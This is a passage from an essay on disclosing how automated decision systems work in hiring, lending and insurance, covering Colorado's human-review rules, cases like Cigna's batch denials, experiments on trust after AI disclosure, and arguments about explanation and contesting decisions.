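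The rules that Colorado adopted in November include a hiring example, which Staney describes. A manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The rule still presumes that the score influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot. Relevant evidence includes:

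- an independent review of substantial information other than the output;
- the time reasonably necessary to carry it out;
- the reviewer's authority and expertise;
- a decision that was not consistent with the output.

This is close to what a precise public statement would contain, so employers that keep the evidence in case the Attorney General asks for it could tell applicants most of the same things with little extra work. Seyfarth, another employment law firm, had already observed that either August standard could require organisations to preserve evidence of independent judgement. There is less pressure to do so for now because, Staney reports, a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

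#### Does the presumption punish accurate tools?

The Chamber of Commerce objected to the condition that an output be "consistent with the outcome". In the Chamber's October comments, Crenshaw argues that this condition confuses correlation with causation. An accurate tool and a competent, trained reviewer will often agree, even when the reviewer would have reached the same conclusion alone. The condition therefore "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". Crenshaw adds that it weakens the incentive to have people review decisions at all, and that the act requires an output to affect the outcome, not just to match it.

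The statistical point is correct, and it is stronger in hiring than the Chamber suggests. When most applicants are rejected anyway, agreement between the model's scores and the recruiter's decisions is very weak evidence that the scores influenced those decisions. Suppose the recruiter sees the scores of all 200 applicants, ignores them and invites 20 people, and the model's top 20 has no relation to the recruiter's choices. On average, 162 of the 180 people rejected will still have had a score that pointed to rejection, because nine in ten applicants fall outside the model's top 20.

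However, the presumption is only a starting point, and the employer could test it by hiding the scores from recruiters for a random half of the applications. If recruiters reject 88% of low scorers when they see the scores and 70% when they don't, the scores cause about 18 rejections per 100 low scorers. An applicant could never run this test, so it is fair to put the burden of proof on the employer.

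The employer can also have recruiters enter "invite" or "reject" before they see the score. Standard 1 listed a judgement recorded before the decision-maker saw the output as possible evidence against influence. Recording the judgement first takes seconds per application and makes it harder for the score to sway the recruiter.

"Penalises" is also a strong word for what is mainly a duty to explain the decision and offer ways to challenge it. A more accurate tool would agree with recruiters more often and so lead to more explanations. That is a real burden for an employer with thousands of applicants, but the burden is paperwork, and better tools should produce fewer errors to correct afterwards.

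Crenshaw proposed replacing the condition with a test of the reviewer's authority, understanding and independence. Deleting the condition without replacing it would have the opposite effect from the one the Chamber wanted. The wording that Staney quotes suggests that the adopted presumption applies whenever a decision-maker sees a score. If so, it treats accurate and inaccurate tools alike but covers more decisions than before.

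### When the stated role and the real one differ

The best-known example of human review that was mostly a formality comes from the health insurer Cigna. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described a system called PxDx, which flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

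At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that processing 50 claims took ten seconds. The doctors didn't open the patients' files, although regulators expected medical directors to examine records before rejecting a claim as medically unnecessary. Cigna estimated in a company document that only 5% of people would appeal.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures, that patients had already been treated by the time it was used, and that it was simple sorting technology, not AI. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little to a patient with a bill. Telling the patient "a doctor reviewed your claim" would have been misleading either way. The patient would have had a good reason to appeal if told "a doctor approved this denial in a batch of 50 without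 opening your file."

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had claimed the product eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders needed human help (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc.*, 2025). Workers in countries such as the Philippines listened in and entered or corrected the orders. For a time, Presto had also failed to disclose that another company owned the speech recognition in its commercial units.

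The Commission acted because Presto had misled investors. It has no general duty to protect diners, who may have had different reasons to care. A person abroad could hear them, and a wrong order might have come from a tired worker rather than the software. US prosecutors brought a similar case in April 2025 against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that Saniger had told investors the app used AI to complete purchases when its automation rate was effectively zero and contractors did the work by hand.

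Some driverless cars also rely on human work that is hidden or partly hidden from the public. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that some of the staff who assist its driverless taxis remotely are in the Philippines. Waymo says these staff advise the car when it meets a confusing situation and do not drive it. The company had published a description of remote assistance in 2024, so it had not concealed the role. But a passenger who knew only that people can help the car would not have known where they worked or what they could make the car do. A cyclist next to the car is also affected but, not being a customer, would have had even less reason to look for the description.

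The robot maker 1X was more open when it began selling its household robot NEO in October 2025. It told buyers that an employee could operate the robot remotely, at times the owner had scheduled, to do chores the robot had not yet learned. This may be the most important fact about the architecture of a machine with cameras inside someone's home. The owner's guests also need to know it, but they don't receive the sales material.

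### Does a "human reviewed" label reassure people?

If the label had no effect on people, a misleading one would do less harm. The experiments point in different directions.

Naomi Aoki's 2021 study found that assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop" increased their trust in AI. The study was an online experiment in Japan about using AI to help prepare nursing care plans.

Mirela Yurrita and colleagues found no such benefit in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They gave 267 participants a scenario about a loan decision and varied whether the decision came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight affected either. A study of this size could have missed a small effect,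 but the comparison is still useful because participants did respond to the other two features.

In *When AI Moderates Online Content* (2022), Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar told 676 people that AI, a human or both had classified posts involving hate speech or suicidal thoughts. On average, participants trusted AI as much as humans. Those who associated machines with accuracy and objectivity trusted the AI more, while those who thought machines incapable of subjective judgement trusted it less. Letting people suggest changes to the system also increased trust by giving them a sense of control.

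The result of a decision can matter more to people than who made it. Christina Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly attributed them to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision made a bigger difference. A rejected applicant will almost always disagree with the decision, so a line about human review may do little to console them.

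These studies mostly measured reactions to a description. A company whose reviewers spend 1.2 seconds per case could provide as much reassurance by using the same words. A vague label therefore can't help people judge how much to trust the review, since they can't tell good review from bad. It could also discourage the people who most need to appeal.

*Putting a human in the loop* (2024), by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, suggests that even sincere review can work poorly. Its 292 participants made predictions with help from either an algorithm or another person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and 7 percentage points more often if they could adjust its recommendation. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was least accurate, and the option to adjust it made the final decisions less accurate. The participants were reviewing advice for themselves, so trained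 recruiters or doctors might do better.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that requiring it can lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

A simple experiment would help settle how much precision matters. One group of patients would read that a doctor had reviewed their claim, a second that a doctor had spent 1.2 seconds on it without opening the file, and a third would read nothing about review. If the second group trusted the denial least and appealed most, the extra detail would have made a difference.

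### Are human decision-makers any less opaque?

Before employers used software to screen applications, a recruiter might have skimmed 1,000 CVs and rejected most of them without recording why. Employers did not disclose how fast the recruiter read or what the recruiter was thinking. Why should they have to disclose more now that they use software?

John Zerilli and colleagues raise this objection in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argue that many demands for explainable AI set an unrealistically high standard. People have limited insight into how they reach their own decisions, and society accepts reasons from them, such as "the applicant lacked experience", without an account of their brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues think similar explanations should generally be enough for AI.

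This is a strong argument against requiring employers to explain a model's internal workings, but a much weaker one against disclosing the architecture. An employer can tell applicants that nobody read their applications without describing anyone's mental processes, and institutions already give similar information about human decisions. A court's rules state how many judges hear a case and who hears the appeal. A university can say that two examiners mark each paper without explaining how either examiner thinks.

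The objection could also be a reason to expect more disclosure about human processes rather than less about automated ones. If a recruiter skims 1,000 CVs for five seconds each without software, applicants have as much reason to know this as they would if software had read them. An employer that had to describe both kinds of process in the same way would have no incentive to exaggerate the human's role.

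In some respects a different standard for software is justified. A faulty scoring model can reject the same person at every employer that uses it, whereas a careless recruiter affects only the applicants they see. Software is also easier to test, because an employer can run a CV through the model again with one date changed. A recruiter asked to reconsider will remember the first answer and may invent a reason for it. In their reply to the objection, *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

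Zerilli and colleagues' comparison fits least well where people and software share the work. The recruiter can say that the system ranked the applications, the supplier can say that the employer makes the decisions, and both statements are true. SCHUFA gave OQ this kind of answer. Reasons alone would not have shown OQ who had really decided. To learn that, OQ would have needed to know how often the bank lent to people with low scores.

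## What disclosure does to trust

If the bank had told OQ that it almost always refused people with low scores, she would probably have trusted it less, and it would have lost some goodwill. Her only loss would have been the mistaken belief that the bank had weighed her application for itself.

### The right amount of trust

Disclosure should therefore aim for calibrated trust, which matches the system's reliability, rather than as much trust as possible. A fall in trust harms the deployer, which may receive fewer applications or more complaints. It harms the public only if the system deserved the trust.

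Suppose two employers use similar hiring software. The careful employer's parser garbles 1% of CVs, and staff check a sample. The careless employer's parser garbles 10%, and nobody checks. The table uses invented numbers to show how much applicants might trust each employer, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What applicants learn | Trust in the careful employer | Trust in the careless employer | Average |
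|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| "We use AI" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The steps, the error rate and the checks | 7 | 3 | 5 |

A researcher who recorded only average trust would report the same one-point fall for both kinds of disclosure. But the bare notice makes applicants trust the careful employer less for no good reason, while the fuller description moves trust in the right direction for both employers.

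Most experiments measure only how much people trust a system, and they keep the system's quality constant. They can show how much trust a deployer loses through disclosure, but not whether disclosure benefits the public.

### Thirteen experiments on admitting to AI use

In all 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which had more than 5,000 participants in total, people trusted someone less for admitting to having used AI. The tasks included routine emails, application letters, tax refund estimates and advertisements. The people judging included students, legal analysts and hiring managers, according to EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, a summary by the two researchers.

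Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

The grading experiment comes closest to a decision about people. Glessmer (2025) points out that students also trusted the professor less than one who said that a teaching assistant had done the grading, so delegation alone doesn't explain the drop.

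Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to a loss of perceived legitimacy, meaning that people no longer see the behaviour as proper in its setting. In their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they asked people about an acquaintance who disclosed using ChatGPT for hiring decisions, and 76 participants who found this inappropriate explained why. Some said it wasn't common practice, while others thought the acquaintance was "taking the easy route" or would fail to see the real person behind the application. Since the analysis left out everyone without concerns, it can't show how common such objections are.

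The follow-up also included an experiment in which 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company whose managing director had sent a colleague a termination letter. Those who saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT gave an average trust score of 2.38, about 15% lower than the others' average of 2.81. They also rated the director as less committed and less authentic, and the director's way of working as less typical.

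Schilke and Reimann argue that AI use first strikes people as unusual, which sets off their other doubts, so the trust penalty may shrink as AI use becomes routine. But in their 2025 results, the penalty was no smaller among people who knew AI well and used it often. It was smaller, though still present, among those who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

#### Softer wording and silence

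Trust still fell when gentler wording said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed its output. It also made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

Exposure by someone else, for example with an AI detector, reduced trust more than disclosure did. This gives a deployer a reason to disclose only if it expects to be found out. Suppose an employer loses 16 points of trust if it discloses and 24 if it is exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three (16/24). Applicants receive the same rejection email whether or not the employer used AI, so the real chance is probably much lower. An employer that cares only about its reputation therefore has good reason to keep quiet, which supports a legal duty to disclose.

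A duty to disclose doesn't prevent the loss of trust, however. In August 2023 Kickstarter, a website where people fund creative projects, began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared projects that used AI with other projects before and after the change. The policy reduced the money that AI projects raised by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%. Projects that relied more heavily on AI lost more, while those with specific and sincere disclosures lost less. Very upbeat disclosures made the loss worse.

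This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because the backers were spending their own money. But funding totals can't show whether they became better at choosing, because that depends on whether the AI projects went on to deliver worse products.

### What extra detail adds

When the law requires deployers to tell people that they use AI, any resulting loss of trust occurs whether or not they also disclose the system's architecture. To judge the effect of disclosing architecture, it is therefore more useful to compare a bare notice with a fuller account of the system.

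The study closest to that question is *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026). In it, 40 people recruited around a research campus read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read eight with a one-line disclosure, for example that an AI tool had largely generated the article. The other group read eight with a detailed disclosure, which included a list of the tasks AI had performed, a note that human editors had reviewed the text, and an address for reporting errors.

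The researchers excluded six people who had not noticed or read a disclosure, although the instructions had told them to. The results for the other 34 were as follows:

| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles only | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Chose to subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
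| Checked an article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The fall in trust scores was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles, and scores for political articles hardly changed. The fall in subscriptions was just short of significant overall, but it was significant for articles that AI had largely written, where 22% subscribed. Judging by the percentages, only 18 people saw the detailed version, so the 22% is four readers.

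The researchers had planned to interpret the extra source-checking as distrust, but in interviews readers mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust as their reason for checking. Checking is also a good way to calibrate trust, because readers can find out whether the article deserves it.

The detailed version differed from the one-line version in content as well as length. For lightly edited articles, the one-line version mentioned only an extra layer of editing just before publication, while the detailed version listed AI's help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to learning that AI had done more, rather than to the length of the disclosure.

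Another problem is that every participant read the unlabelled articles first, so boredom or practice could explain part of any difference from the later sessions. This matters less when comparing the one-line and detailed groups, because both read their labelled articles later.

The study is good evidence that a candid account with a promise of human review doesn't always reassure people. Its sample of 34 is too small to show how large the effect is. All the participants had used AI before, and someone reading about fashion has much less at stake than someone applying for a job.

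#### When detail reassured people

*How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports on work by Trusting News, which advises journalists, with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that added AI disclosures to real stories. Of the readers who answered a survey about the disclosures, 42% said they were less likely to trust the story and 30% said they were more likely to. These readers were volunteers and probably had stronger feelings about AI than most.

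The organisation also ran experiments with a roughly representative sample of Americans. One compared labels of increasing length. People had most confidence in the news organisation when there was no label, or when the label said that no AI had been used. Among the labels that disclosed AI use, confidence was lowest when the label said only that AI had been used. It rose as the label added how the newsroom had used AI, then that a person had reviewed the result, and finally why the newsroom had used AI.

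The two studies may disagree because they added different information to their disclosures. Trusting News mostly added reasons for confidence, while Prajod and colleagues also revealed further tasks that AI had performed. An employer's description could do either. "We reject 800 applications unread" would worry most applicants, whereas "we check 40 of the rejected CVs by hand" might reassure them. If both statements are true, calibrated trust requires both reactions.

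Longer labels were also easier to notice. More than 80% of people noticed labels at the bottom or side of an article, but on average only 44% noticed labels that appeared when the reader moved the cursor over them. This is a drawback of giving details only on request, an approach suggested by 8 of the 11 people who preferred a single line in Prajod and colleagues' study. If an employer puts the description of its pipeline behind a small icon, many applicants will probably miss it.

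#### Differences between settings

The same label can have opposite effects in different settings. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2025 study in which 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, were shown AI-generated material. A simple label on a chatbot that replied to social media posts made students trust it more and want to interact with it, while a simple label on an AI-generated news image made them trust the content less. A longer label on the images, with an added instruction to judge carefully, made students less willing to share the posts.

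Half of the news posts contained false stories. The images in both the real and false stories were made with AI, and the labels disclosed only that, so they didn't help students tell which stories were false. The study also had only 54 usable questionnaires divided among three groups, too few to support conclusions about small differences between the groups.

Attitudes to AI in China may explain some of the warmth towards the chatbot. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of the Chinese public said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

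Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *The Transparency Dilemma*, found a more uniform effect on credibility in a survey experiment with 207 people. Participants considered AI a less credible news source whatever the topic. The AI label made them less willing to share political news, but not other news, and it didn't make them feel more manipulated.

#### A grade lower than expected

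Unlike these readers, the learners in *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) had a personal interest in the result, because their grades counted towards a certificate. The 103 learners graded one another's essays in an online course, and an algorithm then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Each learner received one of three levels of explanation and then answered questions that Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6.

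| What the learner saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm adjusts grades | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, with the original grades and the adjustments to them | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The level of explanation mattered only to disappointed learners. They trusted the grading more after reading about the procedure, but not when they also saw the original grades. Kizilcec suggests that these figures either confused them or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Each cell of the table contains only about 17 people on average, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

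Rejected applicants resemble the disappointed learners, so the experiment suggests that an outline of the steps could increase their trust and a copy of their own data could reduce it. But that copy is also the best place to look for a parsing error, so it may be the most useful thing to disclose even if it reassures applicants least.

### Does trust follow accuracy?

The learners' extra trust was probably deserved, since earlier research had found that similar adjustments made peer grades about 30% more accurate. But the explanation would presumably have reassured them just as much if the algorithm had been faulty. To test whether people's trust matches an algorithm's accuracy, researchers have to vary that accuracy or at least tell people about it.

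In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026), an AI graded short answers by 155 American computing students and gave them feedback. About half of the students also learned how the grader worked, how many real answers the researchers had tested it on, and how often it had been right. They rated its accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 0.59 in the other group, but were no more willing to let it grade their exams. Telling people that a system is accurate can evidently raise their opinion of its accuracy without making them more willing to be judged by it. However, these students already knew that they could appeal to the course staff, and willingness was fairly high in both groups.

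In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. Each system had a stated rate of wrongly rejecting qualified applicants, either 10%, 20% or 30%, and the researchers varied the other features independently.

| Change in the system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
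|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 percentage points |
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human can review a rejection | 15.6 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits it for bias | 6.8 |

The job seekers in this study used the error rate when they had it. An employer that published one could expect it to steer people towards the more reliable system, which a notice saying only that AI is in use can't do. The study measured choices rather than trust, and nobody was actually applying for a job, but the result suggests that publishing error rates could help people match their trust to a system's reliability.

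The results for human involvement are less encouraging. A system in which AI screens first was almost as attractive as one in which a human decides every case with AI's advice. In the hiring example, screening by AI first would leave 800 people without a human decision. The choice screen summarised this system as "AI screens applicants first, human decides", and some job seekers may not have realised that the human would see only those who passed.

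Wang and colleagues also found that job seekers valued explanations about equally at every error rate. If people valued them mainly for catching mistakes, they should have wanted them more when mistakes were common. Many may want an explanation as a sign of respect, in which case they could be satisfied with one that doesn't help them find an error.

#### Learning from experience

People who use a system repeatedly can calibrate their trust without disclosure. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which trust tended to rise with experience if a system was at least 70% accurate, and to fall otherwise. In another study it cites, people's trust was influenced by both the accuracy they read about and the accuracy they observed.

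A recruiter can learn this way by comparing hundreds of summaries with the original CVs. A rejected applicant sees only one result and never finds out whether it was right, so they have to rely on a published error rate instead of experience.

Information about performance can also lead people to trust a system too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were lies, with predictions from an AI. Showing them the model's performance and uncertainty discouraged them from blindly following its accusations, but they also wrongly rejected accusations the model was confident about.

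Other studies found that people trusted algorithmic scores too much. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) found that people shown fundamentally wrong scores changed their behaviour towards what the scores predicted. Colorado's required disclosures carry this risk because they will sometimes include a score. An applicant who received 41 out of 100 because the parser garbled their CV might conclude that they are unsuited to the work and stop applying for similar jobs. A sentence about how the parser can fail would give them a reason to doubt the score.

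Glessmer cites work by Shekar and colleagues on people who trusted AI medical advice too much despite its low accuracy. PsyPost reports a similar mistake among experts in a study of grading, who were more likely to accept wrongly harsh decisions if they believed these came from AI rather than a human colleague. An AI label can therefore increase reviewers' trust in a bad decision, even though it reduces people's trust in an author.

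A direct test of calibration for hiring would be fairly simple. Researchers could use two screening systems, one that wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants and one that wrongly rejects 15%, and give each system's applicants either a bare notice or a full description. If the descriptions improved calibration, the difference in trust between the two systems would be larger among people who had read them.

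### Why people ask for disclosure and then trust less

In earlier research by Trusting News, 94% of people wanted journalists to be open about using AI. Two thirds of the readers in Prajod and colleagues' study preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it lowered trust.

People may want disclosure even when it lowers their trust. Someone buying a used car wants to know whether it has been in a crash, even though they will offer less if it has. Schilke similarly says in Ober's article that a person can gain less trust by being open than they lose through what they reveal.

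Many people assume that a human did the work unless they hear otherwise. Disclosure corrects this assumption and removes some of the trust based on it, so deployers who don't disclose keep trust that they may not deserve.

Surveys and experiments also measure different things. A survey question such as "Should news organisations disclose AI use?" is about a rule for everyone, while an experiment measures how people react to one organisation that has followed it. A person can sincerely support the rule and still think less of each organisation that admits to using AI. EGADE describes a related inconsistency, in which people criticise others for using AI while using it themselves.

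People may want a detailed statement to exist without intending to read it. Six participants in Prajod and colleagues' study expected readers to skip the long version, and some compared this to clicking through cookie notices. Wanting a detailed statement could still be reasonable, since a journalist or a union could read it for them.

The participants in that study who preferred detailed disclosures also overlapped only partly with those who lost trust. About half of the 34 had read only one-line disclosures during the experiment and first saw the detailed ones in the final interview. Some who preferred the detailed version might have trusted the articles less if the articles had come with it.

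### From authors to institutions

Most of this research concerns people who use AI to make something, such as an article, an advertisement or a letter, so it is unclear how much of it applies to an employer, a bank or a benefits agency.

The loss of legitimacy probably extends to other settings where people expect personal judgement. The objections to the manager who used ChatGPT for hiring decisions concerned a decision rather than a piece of writing, and an applicant could easily raise them against an employer. Such objections seem less likely in consumer lending, where automated credit scores have been normal for decades.

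Suspicions of laziness should matter less for institutions than for individual writers. Readers who learn that a journalist used AI may feel that the journalist avoided the work they were paying for. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI label made people consider the writer less qualified and less hard-working, but didn't change their trust in the quality of the text. Job applicants want to know whether an employer judged them correctly and don't expect it to put effort into a rejection for its own sake, so a description of the system that includes error rates and checks has a better chance of changing their minds.

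Institutions may also lose less trust once everyone uses AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that penalties for AI-written text arise where people believe that only some of the content comes from AI. Kickstarter backers could move their money to a project with no AI use to disclose. Job applicants will find it harder to avoid AI if most large employers screen with it. In a survey of executives that Wang and colleagues cite, more than 90% of those whose companies had a recruitment management system used it to filter or rank candidates. If nearly every employer discloses AI screening, applicants can compare employers only by the details of those disclosures.

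Disclosure can also help the people being assessed in ways that a trust score doesn't capture. *From Opacity to Transparency* reports eight studies of job interviews assessed by algorithms. Interviewees felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively than when a human assessed them, but transparency about the assessment brought both close to the levels seen with a human. Transparency helped the evaluators less. When they could see AI scores, they relied on them and discounted their own judgement, although the scores didn't distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. An employer that explains its system to applicants may still need to correct how much its recruiters trust that system.

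The largest difference is that customers can usually leave. Readers who distrust an outlet cancel their subscriptions, so the outlet has to take their reaction seriously. Someone who needs a job, a loan or a benefit often has to apply whatever they think of the system. Their distrust does the institution little harm, and it helps them only if it leads them to check their data or challenge the decision.

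## Whether disclosure helps people contest decisions

Applicants who distrust a hiring system need some information to decide whether to challenge it. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that they have a right to get that information from institutions.

### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. He can't show that he is innocent, and he couldn't have avoided punishment by following the rules, because nobody had explained them to him. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules an institution adopts, to plan one's life around them, and to hold the institution to account when it misapplies them.

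The argument covers institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute jobs or credit. Vredenburgh holds that institutions with so much power over people's prospects are fair and legitimate only if people can follow their rules and correct their mistakes. A bureaucracy with obscure rules fails this test, as does an opaque algorithm.

Vredenburgh argues that an institution should explain the main rules that connect people's circumstances to outcomes, and why those rules are appropriate. She doesn't think it needs to give a full account of the pipeline, publish code or reconstruct how a program handled one person. In one of her examples, Robodebt, people could correct mistaken debts once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, without knowing how the system had produced their own notice.

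In the hiring example, the main rules are that a model ranks applicants on data from their CVs and that the employer rejects everyone ranked below 200th. To explain these rules, the employer would have to describe part of the architecture, not just give the reason for a single rejection. The argument therefore supports disclosing any step that works as a rule, but gives much less support to naming the supplier or the model's version.

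Vredenburgh also uses the case of Kyle Behm to explain why people need the justification for a rule. In 2012 and 2013 Behm applied for low-skill service jobs and was rejected each time. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, but his earlier employers had not complained about his behaviour. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and might not see that a "red" score gave them grounds for complaint. If the employers had been required to explain why the test mattered for the job, Behm could have disputed their explanation.

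Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation in *No right to an explanation*. According to MINT Research's summary of their argument, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025), such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh accepts part of this, treating explanation as a right only where the burden it imposes is tolerable. She considers one job application less important than one credit decision. For hiring, her account allows a weaker duty, under which an employer must justify its process once there is evidence of unfairness.

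Vredenburgh's argument can still hold if few people ever appeal, because it defends an ability, and people can value an ability they seldom use, as most tenants do with the right to sue a landlord. Low use matters more for cost. An employer that writes individual explanations pays for each one, including those that nobody acts on. A description of the steps costs about the same whether five applicants read it or five hundred, so low use is a weaker objection to disclosing the architecture than to providing individual explanations.

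### When an appeal is worth the trouble

Information can change whether someone appeals by changing what they expect to gain. In a simple model, a person appeals when p × B is greater than c, where p is their estimated chance of winning, B is the benefit of winning, and c is the burden of appealing in money, time and stress. If B is €1,000 and c is equivalent to €80, they appeal when they think their chance of winning is above 8%.

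| What the applicant learns | Believed chance (p) | Expected gain (p × B) | Appeals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the employer rejected them | 5% | €50 | No |
| The parser misread their CV | 40% | €400 | Yes |
| Two people reviewed their application | 2% | €20 | No |

Disclosure can therefore deter appeals as well as encourage them. If the two reviewers read the CV carefully, the third applicant is right to give up and saves €80. If they approved a batch of rejections without opening any files, as Cigna's doctors did, the same disclosure discourages someone who may have a good case. Disclosure should help people with good cases recognise them and help others avoid a wasted effort, so a rise in appeals alone does not show that it has succeeded.

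A description of the pipeline reveals only that a parser could have made a mistake, so it can't put anyone in the second row. But it can give people a reason to check. In the hiring example, the parser garbled 30 of the 800 CVs below the cut-off, or 3.75%. Finding such an error is worth €320 to the applicant (€400 minus the €80 cost of appealing), so a check is worth €12 on average (3.75% of €320). An applicant who knew the error rate would sensibly request their data if that took a few clicks, but not if it took a letter and a copy of their passport. The description and easy access to data therefore work much better together than separately.

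Deployers and lawmakers can also reduce c, the burden of contesting a decision. In a comment published by Contestability on Colorado's draft rules, Thornhill asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. This matters most to people who already receive a benefit or service. If a disabled person loses home care during a three-month appeal, those months without care are part of the burden, and the person may accept a wrong decision to avoid it.

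### Contesting a decision or changing oneself

Much of the advice that automated systems give to rejected people doesn't help them appeal. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contestability from *recourse*. People who seek recourse accept the decision and change their circumstances to get a different result next time, while people who contest a decision believe it was wrong and look for evidence to overturn it. For example, advice to get a forklift licence and apply again is advice on recourse, and it is useless to an applicant who has held the licence for years.

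Freiesleben and colleagues define a wrong decision by the organisation's own standards. For a bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay, they separate three decisions:

- **The decision that fits the facts**, d\* = y. Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not.
- **The best decision that accurate data allow**, d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ. Here x is the applicant's true data, p(x) is the real probability that someone with that data repays, and τ is the threshold above which the bank lends.
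- **The decision the bank actually makes**, d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here x̃ is the data on file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

Suppose τ is 90%. The bank's file includes a debt that the applicant has already paid off, so the model estimates an 85% chance of repayment and the bank refuses the loan. With the correct data, the estimate would be 95% and the bank would approve the loan, so the applicant has "epistemic" grounds to contest the refusal. If the data were correct and the chance really was 85%, but this applicant would have repaid, the grounds would be "normative". Normative grounds are stronger in principle but very hard to prove, because nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid a loan that the bank never made.

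The usual explanations rarely establish either. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an explanation conflicts with common sense, it shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among similar cases. For example, an explanation might show that the applicant would have had a better chance if they had asked for a larger loan. The model must then be wrong about some similar application, but its refusal of this one could still be correct.

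Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to reverse the decision. The statement "you would have got an interview if you had been white" would easily meet this standard. But many such statements can be true of the same rejection, and the employer chooses which one to send. It could truthfully tell the same applicant that one more year of experience would have got them an interview.

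Their remedy is to let people test a limited number of their own "what if" questions on the model. An applicant could change one date or remove one qualification and see whether the result changes. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) develops a similar proposal that allows up to 50 queries and requires them to be run on the version of the model that made the decision.

### What can overturn a decision

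Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an organisation to reverse a decision if it takes its own standards seriously. A description of the architecture helps a person find some of these kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | What the architecture adds |
|---|---|---|
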